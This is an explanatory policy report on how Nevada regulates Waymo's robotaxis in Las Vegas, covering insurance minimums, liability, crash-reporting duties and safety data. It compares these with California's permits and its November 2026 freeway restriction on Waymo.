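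A company with a permit has 30 days to notify the Authority of any change in its insurance, so its policy could lapse for almost a month before the Authority found out. The Authority might not be able to fine the company, because a fine requires a violation that is willful and endangers public safety. A company could argue that a lack of insurance doesn't endanger public safety, since it leaves injured people unpaid but doesn't make a crash more likely.

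### One car at four moments

Suppose a Waymo hits a pedestrian near the Strip. The insurance that section 706B.300 requires depends on when the crash happens:

- 9:00 p.m.: The car is cruising empty and Waymo hasn't assigned it a ride. The section requires no insurance for this crash.
- 9:05 p.m.: Waymo has accepted a request from a guest at the Venetian, and the car is on its way. It is still empty, but the $1.5 million requirement applies.
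- 9:20 p.m.: The guest is in the car. The $1.5 million requirement still applies.
- 9:31 p.m.: The guest has gotten out at Allegiant Stadium, and the car pulls away with no new request. The requirement no longer applies.

The ride lasts until every passenger has "fully" left the car, so a passenger with one foot on the curb is still on the ride. If the last passenger gets out and closes the door, and the car then runs over their foot, the ride has already ended. There is no gap between rides if Waymo has accepted another request for the car by then, so gaps would be less common when demand is high.

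Nevada's ordinary insurance law fills a small part of the gap, because a robotaxi still needs the minimum coverage required for any other car. In 2018 Nevada raised that minimum to $25,000 for one person's injuries, $50,000 for all injuries in a crash and $20,000 for property damage. The insurance required for one injured pedestrian therefore falls from $1.5 million to $25,000 as soon as the passenger gets out. Neither Waymo's draft order nor the Authority's announcement sets a higher minimum for these periods.

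If the same empty car were out on a test, the DMV's $5 million requirement would apply.

Other ride services don't have such a large gap. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 523* (2025) set the current amounts for ride-hailing cars with human drivers and for "monitored autonomous vehicles", which may include Motional's supervised cars:

| Vehicle | Waiting for a request | During a ride |
|---|---|---|
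| Driverless robotaxi | $25,000 per person, $50,000 per crash, $20,000 for property | $1.5 million |
| Ride-hailing car with a human driver | $50,000 per person, $100,000 per crash, $25,000 for property | $1 million |
| Monitored autonomous vehicle | $1 million | $1 million |

A monitored car must therefore have $1 million in insurance whenever it is operating, while an empty robotaxi needs no more insurance than a family car. This is hard to justify, because a robotaxi has nobody on board to correct a mistake. Waymo may well carry more insurance than that between rides anyway, since a serious crash could cost it millions, but chapter 706B doesn't require it to.

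### When $1.5 million runs out

Suppose a Waymo carrying a passenger hits a group of people in a crosswalk, and each of them has $400,000 in medical bills, lost wages and other losses. The required $1.5 million in insurance would cover the losses of three people, but would fall $100,000 short for four. If eight people were injured, their losses would total $3.2 million, and an equal split of the insurance would pay each of them about 47% of their losses. If the car had been waiting for a ride request instead, an equal split of the ordinary $50,000 minimum would pay each of the eight $6,250.

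A single injury can also use up the $1.5 million. If a 30-year-old's care costs $100,000 a year, the money would last 15 years, ignoring inflation and interest, with nothing left for lost wages.

The required insurance doesn't limit what Waymo owes. If a court held Waymo responsible for the full $3.2 million and Waymo had only the minimum insurance, it would have to pay the remaining $1.7 million itself. Waymo could probably afford this, but a small company might go bankrupt, and the injured people generally couldn't collect from its parent company just because the parent owned it. The minimum therefore matters most when the operator has little money of its own.

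### Who is liable when nobody was driving

Liability insurance pays only when someone it covers is legally responsible. According to the summary of the Nevada Legislature's *AB69* (2017), the required insurance is for "the payment of tort liabilities", which are debts for wrongfully harming someone.

A Waymo was in a crash in Las Vegas in July 2026, before the company had its permit. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* (2026) republished Waymo's description from a federal crash report. The Waymo was slowing for a stop sign when an SUV hit it from behind, struck a utility pole and then hit the Waymo again. Both people in the SUV went to the hospital, the driver with serious injuries. If Waymo's description is accurate, Waymo probably owes them nothing, no matter how much insurance it has.

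Nevada's two robotaxi chapters have no general rule on who is liable when a driverless car causes a crash, so an injured person would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law.

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. Nobody was driving the car, but people at Waymo decided which software to release and whether to keep the fleet running. If they did nothing after learning that an update made the cars yield late to pedestrians, an injured pedestrian would have a strong case. Evidence that the car broke a traffic law would also help, especially if the court treated Waymo as the driver.

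The case is harder if Waymo tested the software carefully and the car still made a mistake that almost no human would make. A court could compare the car with a careful human driver, or ask only whether Waymo's engineers had been careful. Chapter 482A doesn't specify which test a court should use.

In a product liability case, the pedestrian would have to prove that a defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. Nevada courts generally ask whether a product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Waymo might argue that these rules don't apply to it because it sells rides, not cars. The pedestrian could reply that Waymo also developed the driving system and put it on the road. Either kind of case could be expensive because much of the evidence would be in Waymo's software and driving records, whereas one good witness may be enough when a human driver runs a red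 light.

### Carmakers, hackers and partners

Section 482A.090, the main special rule on liability in chapter 482A, protects companies from claims over changes other people make to their products. If Waymo converts a Jaguar I-Pace and installs a sensor badly, Jaguar isn't liable for a crash that results. But Jaguar can still be liable if the brakes were defective when the car left its factory. The section doesn't protect Waymo from claims over its own conversion.

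Zeekr, which makes the Ojai, could claim the same protection as Jaguar, but its case is less clear. If Zeekr designed the van for Waymo's system from the start, an injured person could argue that nobody "converted" it.

The section also protects the developer of a driving system when an "unauthorized third party" modifies it. If a hacker changes Waymo's software and a car then hits someone, Waymo isn't liable for a defect the hacker introduced. The injured person could still argue that the software's weak security was a defect from the beginning. The rule wouldn't protect Waymo if it had authorized a contractor to make the change.

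When Uber sends a customer a driverless Motional car, the company that has to provide the insurance may not be the one at fault. If the car hits a pedestrian because Motional's software failed to detect them, the pedestrian's best claim may be against Motional, but section 706B.300 requires the network company, Aviari, to have the insurance. It doesn't specify that Aviari's policy must cover Motional. The ride-hailing law more clearly requires the insurer to defend and pay for both the ride-hailing company and the driver or monitored vehicle's provider. Uber and Motional may have dealt with this in their contract, but chapter 706B doesn't require them to.

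Since October 1, 2025, AB 523 has also protected ride-hailing companies from vicarious liability for their drivers, so a company isn't responsible for a driver's mistake merely because of their relationship. Someone hit by a human Uber driver must sue the driver or prove that Uber itself did something wrong. Robotaxi companies have no similar protection under Chapter 706B, and a Waymo has no human driver to sue.

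### Whether $1.5 million is enough

The Authority must report by December 1 each year on whether the $1.5 million minimum is enough, using crash and payment figures from the companies. It sends the report to the full legislature in even-numbered years and to the Legislative Commission, a committee of legislators, in odd-numbered years. The Nevada Legislature's *NRS 706A.270* (2022) gives the Authority a similar duty for ride-hailing insurance.

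The most recent deadline, December 1, 2026, came too early for Waymo's figures. A company's first figures are due seven months after it receives its permit, and its figures for the full first year after 13 months. Zoox, which received its permit in June 2025, was probably the only company that had to submit figures by that deadline. If Waymo got its permit between August 20 and September 14, its first figures are due in March or April 2027 and its full-year figures in September or October. The legislature's 2027 session will be over before the full-year figures are due, so legislators will first be able to use them in 2029 unless there is a special session.

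Those figures may also overstate how adequate the minimum is. They cover only amounts already paid, and people with severe injuries can wait years for a settlement. They also leave out crashes between rides.

Some of the arguments about the minimum come from Nevada's ride-hailing debates. Uber lobbyist John Griffin supported AB 523's cut from $1.5 million to $1 million because it would match the requirement in 48 other states, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada Legislature 2025* (2025). Alison Brasier of the Nevada Justice Association, a trial lawyers' group, also supported the bill. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Rideshare companies' legal liability may face limits in Nevada* quotes Brasier as saying the bill would give the companies stability while ensuring $1 million in coverage.

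The agreement between Uber and the lawyers is weak evidence that $1 million is enough, because it was part of a larger bargain. According to *Nevada's 2025 Legislative Session*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Elser, a ride-hailing company had funded a ballot initiative to cap injury lawyers' fees at 20%, and the lawyers' group had sued to block it. Both sides then agreed to support AB 523 and to stop fighting through legislation and initiatives for six years.

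Supporters of an earlier bill to raise ride-hailing coverage argued that the existing amount was too low for catastrophic crashes, but the bill failed. Harry Heartfield of Uber acknowledged that passengers would probably pay the extra cost, according to The Nevada Globe's *Proposed Bill to Increase Insurance Coverage for Rideshare Drivers Fails*. Robotaxi passengers might also have to pay more if the minimum coverage rose.

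Robotaxi companies could also argue that their cars crash less often. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that a road safety institute called Waymo's crash data promising but narrow, and that an insurers' association wanted credible claims data before pricing automated driving differently. Even if Waymo's crash rate is much lower, this is a better argument for cheaper insurance than for a low minimum, because having fewer crashes doesn't reduce the cost of lifelong care for someone injured in one.

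Inflation is a better reason to raise the minimum. Prices have risen by roughly a third since the legislature set it in 2017, so the same protection would now take about $2 million. But requiring the existing $1.5 million whenever a robotaxi is on the road is more urgent. That would increase the required insurance sixtyfold for a pedestrian hit by an empty car, and it would cost little if companies already insure their cars between rides.

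## Crash reports and what the public can learn from them

Crash reports are one of the main ways to find out how safely Waymo's cars drive in Las Vegas. Nevada keeps most of the information it collects about robotaxi crashes confidential, so residents can learn much more from NHTSA, which publishes individual crash reports.

### Four kinds of report

A company may have to file as many as four kinds of report, depending on what the car was doing and how serious the crash was:

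| Report | What it covers | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing report to the Nevada DMV | Testing crashes with an injury or more than $750 in damage | 10 business days | Only with the company's consent or a court order |
| Summaries to the Authority | Crashes during rides in the first 12 months | 7 and 13 months after the permit | Only as combined figures |
| Incident report to the Authority | Under Tesla's interim permit, any crash, security incident or system failure | 5 working days | Unclear |
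| Federal report to NHTSA | Most crashes with the driving system on | 5 days if serious, otherwise the 15th of the next month | Yes, with some redactions |

The DMV's crash-reporting rule covers only testing. On October 6, Waymo announced that it was testing a new silver version of the Ojai, which would start carrying riders in Las Vegas within weeks. If one of these cars hit a parked truck during a test there and caused $800 in damage, Waymo would have to tell the DMV, but it wouldn't have to report the same crash a month later with a passenger on board. The rule is harder to apply if Waymo tries out new software on a paid trip, which is arguably both a test and a ride.

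### The Authority's two summaries

Section 706B.260 of the Nevada Revised Statutes requires each robotaxi company to submit two crash summaries, one covering its first six months of operation and the other its first 12 months. Each summary gives the number of crashes and the highest, lowest and average amounts paid for injuries or deaths and for property damage.

The Authority uses these figures to assess the insurance minimum. They are poor evidence about safety because they don't include the cause of any crash or the distance the fleet drove. A company that reported ten crashes might have caused all of them, or other drivers might have hit its cars while they were stopped at red lights.

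The deadlines are also flawed because the statute counts the six months from when the company starts operating but the seven-month deadline from the date of the permit. If a company takes the full 120 days allowed to start operating, its first summary is due about three months before the six months end. The second summary has the same problem, so the Authority might never receive figures for the last three months of the company's first year.

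The Authority must keep the summaries confidential, but it includes combined figures in its December 1 report on insurance, in a form that doesn't reveal "the identity of any person". Concealing identities may have been difficult in 2026, because the combined figures were probably Zoox's alone and "person" can include a company. Most readers could guess Zoox's name even if the Authority left it out.

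The statute requires no crash summary after the first 12 months. If Waymo ran 50 cars in its first year and 1,000 in its second, the Authority would get figures only for the 50-car fleet.

### Business reports and company records

Each company must also file a business report by May 15, covering the previous calendar year. It includes the number of trips the company arranged in Nevada and its revenue bracket, but the regulation doesn't require crash data. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Nevada Administrative Code* (2018) makes the report confidential, so the public can't use its trip counts to tell whether twenty crashes happened over 20,000 trips or over two million, which would be much less worrying.

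Waymo must keep records of trips, inspections, complaints and crashes for at least three years. The crash records cover more than the summaries because they include any crash or "other incident" that someone reports to the company, even if the car was empty and waiting for a request.

Under the statute, the Authority can inspect these records only as necessary to investigate complaints, and it can't demand proprietary information. The Authority's regulations purport to allow an inspection or audit at any time during weekday office hours, but the statute prevails if the two conflict. Residents can't read the records, but their complaints can give the Authority's staff a reason to inspect them. The regulations also provide for a public hearing on a formal complaint if there is probable cause, which is one way crash details could become public.

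### Waymo's reporting calendar

If the Authority issued Waymo's permit between August 20 and September 14, 2026, the dates are:

- March 20 to April 14, 2027: Waymo's first crash summary is due.
- May 15, 2027: Waymo's first business report is due, covering 2026.
- September 20 to October 14, 2027: Waymo's second and last required crash summary is due.
- December 1, 2027: The Authority reports to the Legislative Commission, for the first time with figures that include Waymo's.

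If Waymo received its permit on August 20 and began operating with its first public rides on September 14, it will have only six days after the six months end to prepare the first summary.

### Whether Waymo must report each incident to Nevada

Tesla had a much stricter reporting duty while it held its interim permit for ten cars. Popa (2026) reported in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* that Tesla had five working days to tell the Authority about any crash, security incident or system failure, or if one of its cars was disabled on a Nevada road.

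Waymo's draft order, in the Nevada Transportation Authority's August meeting papers, has no similar condition. According to the Authority's announcement after the vote, the permits require companies to report crashes under section 706B.260 and "other events as required by law". The announcement doesn't name these events or give a deadline, although it mentions the 24-hour emergency contact that the commissioners apparently added to the final order. They could have added a deadline too, but Waymo probably doesn't have to send the Authority a prompt report on each crash.

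Tesla had to report every crash involving its ten cars within days, but Waymo may run up to 1,000 cars and report only totals, months later. This difference is hard to justify. A stalled robotaxi blocks a fire truck just as badly under a full permit as under an interim one, though the Authority may have seen Tesla's interim permit as a trial that needed closer supervision. Prompt reporting would also take Waymo little effort, because it could send the Authority a copy of its federal report.

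### The federal order

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires the companies it names to report crashes on public roads that involve automated driving. NHTSA issued the order in 2021 and relaxed it in April 2025. According to its May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency is keeping the order in its current form for now and plans to make it a permanent regulation.

The federal order applies if the driving system was on during the crash or at any point in the 30 seconds before it, whether the car was on a test, carrying a passenger or driving empty. So the federal report is the only one of the four that clearly covers a Waymo waiting for its next ride request.

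A company has five calendar days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to the hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs a tow, or the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The deadline runs from when the company learns of the crash, and an unverified allegation is enough to start it. Other crashes with property damage go into a report due on the 15th of the following month, if at least one of these conditions applies:

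- The damage is likely to exceed $1,000.
- No other vehicle was involved.
- The automated car hit another vehicle or an object.

AAMVA (2026), an association of state motor vehicle administrators, read these conditions differently in a draft comment to NHTSA. It thought that the damage had to exceed $1,000 and that the automated car also had to be either the only vehicle involved or the one that hit the other. On that reading, if another driver hit a Waymo and caused $5,000 in damage but no injury, the crash might go unreported. NHTSA's notice treats the conditions as alternatives, so the $5,000 in damage would be enough to require a report.

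But AAMVA was right that there is a gap. NHTSA gets no report when another car bumps a Waymo and causes only minor damage, even if the Waymo failed to detect the other car and move out of the way. NHTSA replied that reports of "fender bender" crashes are less likely to give it anything to act on. This is reasonable for a single bump, but a dozen similar ones could show that Waymo's cars brake in a way that surprises the drivers behind them.

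Companies also no longer have to file a report for a month in which they had no crashes. If Waymo has no entries for a month, it may have had no reportable crashes, or it may have had some and failed to report them. NHTSA checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies did not report.

### What the federal data show

NHTSA updates its public data every month. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of one record, shows the detail available. It describes a collision at 2:29 p.m., in clear weather, between a heavy truck and a stopped Waymo Jaguar. No injuries were reported, and neither vehicle needed a tow. The record also gives the version of the driving system and Waymo's answer that the car was within its operational design domain.

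Companies can claim that some of the information in their crash reports is confidential business information. NHTSA can't share the information it withholds for this reason with state governments, so Nevada's agencies would have to ask the company for it. Waymo withholds relatively little. *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2026) reported that Waymo and Zoox give detailed public narratives of their crashes.

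The reports can change after publication. Tesla first reported a July 2025 crash involving one of its Austin robotaxis as property damage only, then revised the report to list a minor injury that required hospital treatment. NHTSA uses the latest version of each report in its public charts, so someone who checks only once may miss a correction.

A resident also has to know which vehicle and company names to search for. The federal report on Waymo's July crash in Las Vegas listed the car as a Zeekr RT, not an Ojai. A crash on an Uber trip might appear only under Motional's name, because two companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information about it.

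NHTSA publishes most crash details because this kind of information is already "widely available to the public from law enforcement agencies". That makes Nevada's confidentiality harder to defend. A company has a fair reason to keep its settlements private, since publishing them could encourage larger claims, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of crashes.

### A scrape on the Strip

Suppose that on Tuesday, March 2, 2027, a Waymo with a passenger scrapes a parked delivery van on Las Vegas Boulevard. The van needs $900 in repairs, but there are no injuries and both vehicles can drive away. The four reporting rules apply as follows:

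- Testing report: Waymo doesn't have to file one, because the car was carrying a customer. If the car had been on a test, the report would be due on March 16, and the DMV would keep it confidential.
- Incident report: Waymo probably has no duty to file one. Tesla would have had until March 9 under its interim permit.
- Summary: The scrape adds one crash to Waymo's first summary. If Waymo hasn't paid the van's owner by then, the $900 can't affect the payment figures until the second summary.
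- Federal report: Waymo must report the scrape by April 15. The damage is below $1,000, but the Waymo hit the van.

A resident who saw the scrape could start looking for it in NHTSA's data in late April or May. The Authority's combined figures would come out in December, nine months after the scrape, but nobody could identify the incident from them.

Small changes to the facts would change what the public learns. If the van had scraped a stopped Waymo and caused the same $900 in damage, Waymo wouldn't have to file a federal report, and the resident might never find a record of it. If the passenger had gone to the hospital with a sore neck, Waymo would have to report the crash by March 7, even though that is a Sunday. If the passenger had already gotten out and Waymo hadn't assigned the car another ride, the scrape would appear in the federal data but not in the Authority's summary.

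### Waymo's record in Las Vegas so far

It is too early to judge how safely Waymo has driven in Las Vegas since September 14. The July crash, in which an SUV hit a Waymo from behind, happened two months before the launch. The public has Waymo's account of it because the company had to report it to NHTSA.

Minor crashes since the launch take longer to appear. Waymo had until mid-November to report those from October and has until December 15 to report those from November. In the meantime, police reports and news coverage can reveal only some of them. Police may not come to a minor crash, and reporters are more likely to cover a Waymo that blocks the Strip than one that scrapes a van, so hearing of no crashes is weak evidence that there were none.

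### Waymo's figures from other cities

On September 24, 2026, ten days after the launch, Waymo published an analysis of more than 270 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June. It compared their crash rates with benchmarks for human drivers in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

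Waymo estimated that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes and Waymo's cars had about 185. Those totals work out to about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles for humans and 0.7 for Waymo. Waymo also wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries, an estimate that assumes at least one injured person per crash.

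The analysis counts crashes regardless of fault, so if it had covered Las Vegas in July, it would have counted the crash with the SUV against Waymo.

Independent organizations have been more cautious than Waymo, which called its data "unequivocal". The road safety institute IIHS considered Waymo's crash data promising but narrow. NHTSA warned that it didn't design its reporting system for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. The system also doesn't collect mileage, so outside researchers can count Waymo's reported crashes but need mileage from another source, most likely Waymo itself, to calculate a crash rate.

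Even if human drivers had only half as many injury crashes as Waymo's benchmark assumed, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs. The figures are therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars had a far lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers in those five areas.

### What the figures can show about Las Vegas

None of the five areas is in Nevada, and the data end on June 30, eight days before Waymo's employees began taking driverless rides in Las Vegas. The five areas vary widely, so the results still give some reason to expect a low injury rate in Las Vegas. But they can't show how well the cars handle the Strip's late-night crowds and busy hotel driveways.

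The vehicles also differ. Most of Waymo's Las Vegas cars are Ojais with its sixth-generation system, while older Jaguars probably drove most of the 270 million miles. In a January 2026 letter, Waymo still described the Ojai as a new addition to its paid driverless service in California. Waymo also wrote in the letter that its human benchmarks were for surface streets, so its comparison may be less useful for trips on Interstate 15.

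Crash rates also leave out dangerous mistakes that don't cause a crash. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April 2026 when its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. If a car does this without hitting anything, the crash rate doesn't change and the company doesn't have to file a federal crash report. The recall covered the fifth-generation system, so it doesn't show whether the Ojai has the same fault.

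Las Vegas crash counts are still too small to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers there. If fifty Waymo cars each drove 150 miles a day in the city from the launch to early December, they would cover about 600,000 miles in total. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 2.3 injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark, compared with 0.4 for Waymo's cars at their rate in other cities. Waymo would still have about a 10% chance of no injury crashes if its cars were no safer than human drivers, and about a one in three chance of at least one if they were as safe as in other cities.

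Five million miles would be much more informative, because the expected number of injury crashes would be 19 at the human rate and three or four at Waymo's. Fifty cars would take almost two years to drive that far, but the 1,000 that Waymo may use would take about a month. Residents could then compare Waymo's crash rate in the city with that of human drivers if Waymo published its Las Vegas mileage, which none of these reporting rules requires.

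## How California's rules differ

California's Department of Motor Vehicles can order a company's driverless cars off some roads while leaving them on others. It used that power on November 11, 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Neither of Nevada's agencies clearly has the same power. California is also harder for companies to enter, because the state must approve a company's safety evidence before its cars can carry paying passengers.

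### Three permits from the California DMV

A company has to get its California permits in order:

- Testing with a driver: a trained test driver sits behind the wheel.
- Driverless testing: nobody is in the driver's seat, but the company is still testing the car.
- Deployment: the company can run the cars outside a testing program and offer them to the public.

California authorized testing with a driver in 2012, and driverless testing and deployment in April 2018. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a hearing in June, reported that 36 companies had permits to test with a driver and six had received permits for driverless testing. It said Waymo was the only company with a deployment permit, but elsewhere gave the number as one or two.

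California's current rules date from April 28, 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company testing ordinary-sized cars must drive 50,000 miles at each testing stage before it can move on. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in 50 days.

That distance is weak evidence of safety by itself. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 0.2 injury crashes in 50,000 miles. A system with five times that rate would still have nearly a 40% chance of having none.

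Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the deployment rules, a company applying for a permit must submit its federal crash reports from the past year, along with data on hard braking and on cars that got stuck in traffic lanes. It must also describe its safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe) and the evidence behind it. As in Nevada, much of the application consists of the company's own certifications, but California's officials can disagree with them. The California DMV can consult outside experts about the safety case, and it can refuse a permit if it finds that the cars pose an unreasonable risk.

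One of those certifications addresses something Nevada law does not. The company must certify that its system is designed to obey traffic laws, including local ones, except when breaking one is safer. This applies to empty cars too.

A California deployment permit covers only particular models, areas, types of road and hours. To add an area, a company has to apply again, pay $3,275, update its safety case and drive 25,000 test miles. Waymo could add Reno to its Nevada DMV certification without doing any of this, though it would need the Authority's approval to carry paying passengers there.

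### The Commission's permits

A company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to sell rides. The California DMV's new rules didn't change the Commission's requirements, according to *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. Under the Commission's 2020 rules, companies could give the public driverless rides in pilot programs but could charge for them only in deployment programs.

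Waymo applied to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco on December 12, 2022. The next month, the county's transportation authority asked the Commission to refuse, citing 911 calls about driverless cars that had blocked traffic, in some cases for hours. The Commission approved the application in August 2023, eight months after Waymo filed it.

San Francisco lost, but in its resolution the California Public Utilities Commission acknowledged "continued and emerging challenges" with public safety and planned to address them in later rules. In Nevada, Hartung concluded that Waymo's safety record wasn't a condition for a permit.

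### San Diego and Las Vegas

Waymo announced its San Diego and Las Vegas services on the same day and opened them to the public within two weeks of each other:

| | San Diego | Las Vegas |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo announced the service | November 3, 2025 | November 3, 2025 |
| Permission to operate without a driver | California DMV approved the area on November 21, 2025 | Self-certification, date not public |
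| Request to carry paying passengers | Apparently January 2026 | June 8, 2026 |
| Approval of that request | August 14, 2026 | August 20, 2026 |
| Time from request to approval | About seven months | 73 days |
| First public rides | Early September 2026 | September 14, 2026 |

The November approval covered the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border, including San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* that the Commission approved the same expansion in August. Waymo therefore waited 266 days between the two agencies' approvals.

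Waymo sent the Commission a map of the area and the California DMV's approval letter with its request. It didn't have to meet the new 25,000-mile requirement, because the DMV had approved San Diego five months before adopting that rule. In Las Vegas, Waymo had to file documents on matters such as insurance, fares and vehicle inspections, but neither state agency required its crash history from other cities.

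Comparing San Diego with Las Vegas isn't quite fair to Nevada, because for San Diego, Waymo only had to extend permits it already held, while Las Vegas was its first service in a new state. A company new to California would have to complete both testing stages before it could apply to deploy.

Even so, California's slower process didn't make Waymo open later in San Diego than in Las Vegas. Waymo waited seven months after announcing its Las Vegas service before applying to the Authority, so its own preparations may have mattered more there than the state's speed. In both cities, it opened within about a month of the last major approval. A faster decision might have let it launch earlier in either city if it was otherwise ready.

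### What cities and firefighters can do

Before a deployment, the company must tell local authorities which roads its cars will use, at what times and from what date, but the California DMV's rules don't give those authorities a veto.

California gives local emergency officials more power than Nevada does. Since July 1, 2026, they have been able to send a company an electronic message that marks off an area, such as the streets around a fire. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. It must also answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and the staff who answer must know what the car is doing and be able to move it or let someone at the scene move it.

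These rules address a problem San Francisco had during a power outage on December 20, 2025. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes each. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call.

In a similar outage on the Strip, Waymo's 24-hour contact would have no deadline for answering firefighters, and Clark County couldn't set one.

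### Citing a car with no driver

California police who see a driverless car commit a traffic violation, such as a Waymo running a red light, can now issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" and leave it with the car's registration papers. The company must send the notice to the California DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it urgent. The Assembly's briefing gives the start date for these notices as January 1, 2026, but the regulation itself gives July 1.

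The California DMV has described the notice as a way to "cite" companies, but it carries no set fine. Nevada may be stricter on this point, at least on paper, because an officer there can give Waymo an ordinary ticket if the company is legally the driver of its cars.

A fine may not matter much to a company of Waymo's size. Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety researcher quoted in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, saw some validity in the argument that "just keeping score" could be enough to motivate a company. If a company's cars ran twenty red lights in a month, the California DMV could receive twenty notices and then demand video of each violation, while the Nevada DMV might never hear about similar violations there.

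California's count may be incomplete, however, because the state relies on the company to forward each notice. The officer who makes the traffic stop doesn't have to send the California DMV a copy.

### Insurance and reports

Section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code requires $5 million in insurance or other security for deployed cars. The requirement also applies between rides, so it covers a pedestrian hit by an empty Waymo waiting for a request in San Diego. If the same crash happened in Las Vegas, the required insurance for the pedestrian would be $25,000.

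California also requires several reports from companies that are already carrying passengers:

- Crashes: the company sends the California DMV its full federal crash report by the federal deadline. This duty would continue even if NHTSA ended its own reporting order.
- Mileage: every three months, the company reports how far each car has driven itself.
- Stuck cars: a quarterly report covers each car that stopped in a traffic lane and couldn't continue, including how long it was there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.
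- Recalls: the California DMV gets a copy of any federal defect report on the day the company files it.

California's officials can use the mileage and crash reports to calculate a crash rate for Waymo's cars in the state, but Nevada's officials can't do that from the reports they receive.

California's rules still have gaps. The state gets no report of a crash that is too minor for the federal order, and it counts a car as stuck only if a person has to retrieve it or drive it away. Waymo's cars eventually finished their trips after the San Francisco outage, so many of the 1,593 stops might not have counted.

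### The freeway restriction

On November 5, 2026, three Waymos drove into a closed construction area on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter gives these dates in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The California DMV restricted Waymo's permits five days later and announced the decision on November 17. It found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to its statement quoted in MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), department spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the highway patrol incident had also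 contributed to the order.

The restriction applies only to freeways, where it covers both passenger service and driverless testing. Waymo can still carry passengers on surface streets, and it has continued testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, incorrectly described the restriction as a ban on all California highways.

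Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain before the California DMV decides whether its freeway service can resume. As of November 18, the restriction was still in force and the department had given no timeline for lifting it.

Waymo could request a hearing within five days of receiving the order, and the California DMV would have to hold it within 21 days of the request. The cars would have to stay off the freeways in the meantime.

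Waymo stressed that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, and it called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". They were rare for a company that provides more than half a million trips a week, but three cars entering the same closure suggests a shared fault. Similar incidents had happened on May 18. Waymo paused its freeway rides, updated its software and resumed in late July, but its cars were driving into construction zones again by November.

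The California DMV could be this selective only because of the April rules. Under the old rules, it could suspend or revoke a permit but not restrict it. In August 2023, when cars from Waymo's rival Cruise kept blocking traffic and emergency vehicles, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. If the old rules had still applied in November 2026, the department would have had to reach a similar deal with Waymo, stop the company's whole California service or leave its cars on the freeways.

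### Whether Nevada could have done the same

After the California order, Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. This probably changed little in Las Vegas, because Potter doesn't list the city among those where Waymo offered freeway rides. But suppose Waymo later starts using Interstate 15 and three of its cars drive into a closed work zone there.

| What the California DMV did | Nevada DMV | The Authority |
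|---|---|---|
| Found that the way the cars drove was a hazard | Probably couldn't act on such a finding | Could, but only under its own disputed regulations |
| Barred the cars from freeways immediately | No clear power | Perhaps, for up to 60 days |
| Left the rest of the service running | No clear power | Unclear |
| Restricted driverless testing | Unclear | No, because testing doesn't need its permit |
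| Required proof of a fix before service resumed | No clear power | Not after a suspension ended |

If driverless cars are involved in an incident but hit nothing, the Nevada DMV might hear about it only from the police or the news. The California DMV can demand details about any credible public report, including one on social media, and can suspend a company that doesn't respond.

The Nevada DMV would then struggle to find a violation, because the driving systems would have been working normally and the DMV's rule on obeying traffic law may not cover cars without a human operator. Even if it found a violation, it could impose only a small fine.

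The Authority has a better chance of keeping the cars off the freeway. If Waymo's approved operational design domain doesn't include freeways, the company needs the Authority's permission to add them. The Authority could refuse, though Waymo could challenge the refusal as regulation of driving technology.

If the Authority had already approved freeway driving, it would have to rely on the 60-day suspension in its regulations. It could argue that the power to suspend a whole permit includes the power to suspend only the freeway part. Waymo could challenge either kind of suspension as going beyond the statute. A suspension that began on November 11 would end by January 10, whether or not Waymo had fixed the problem.

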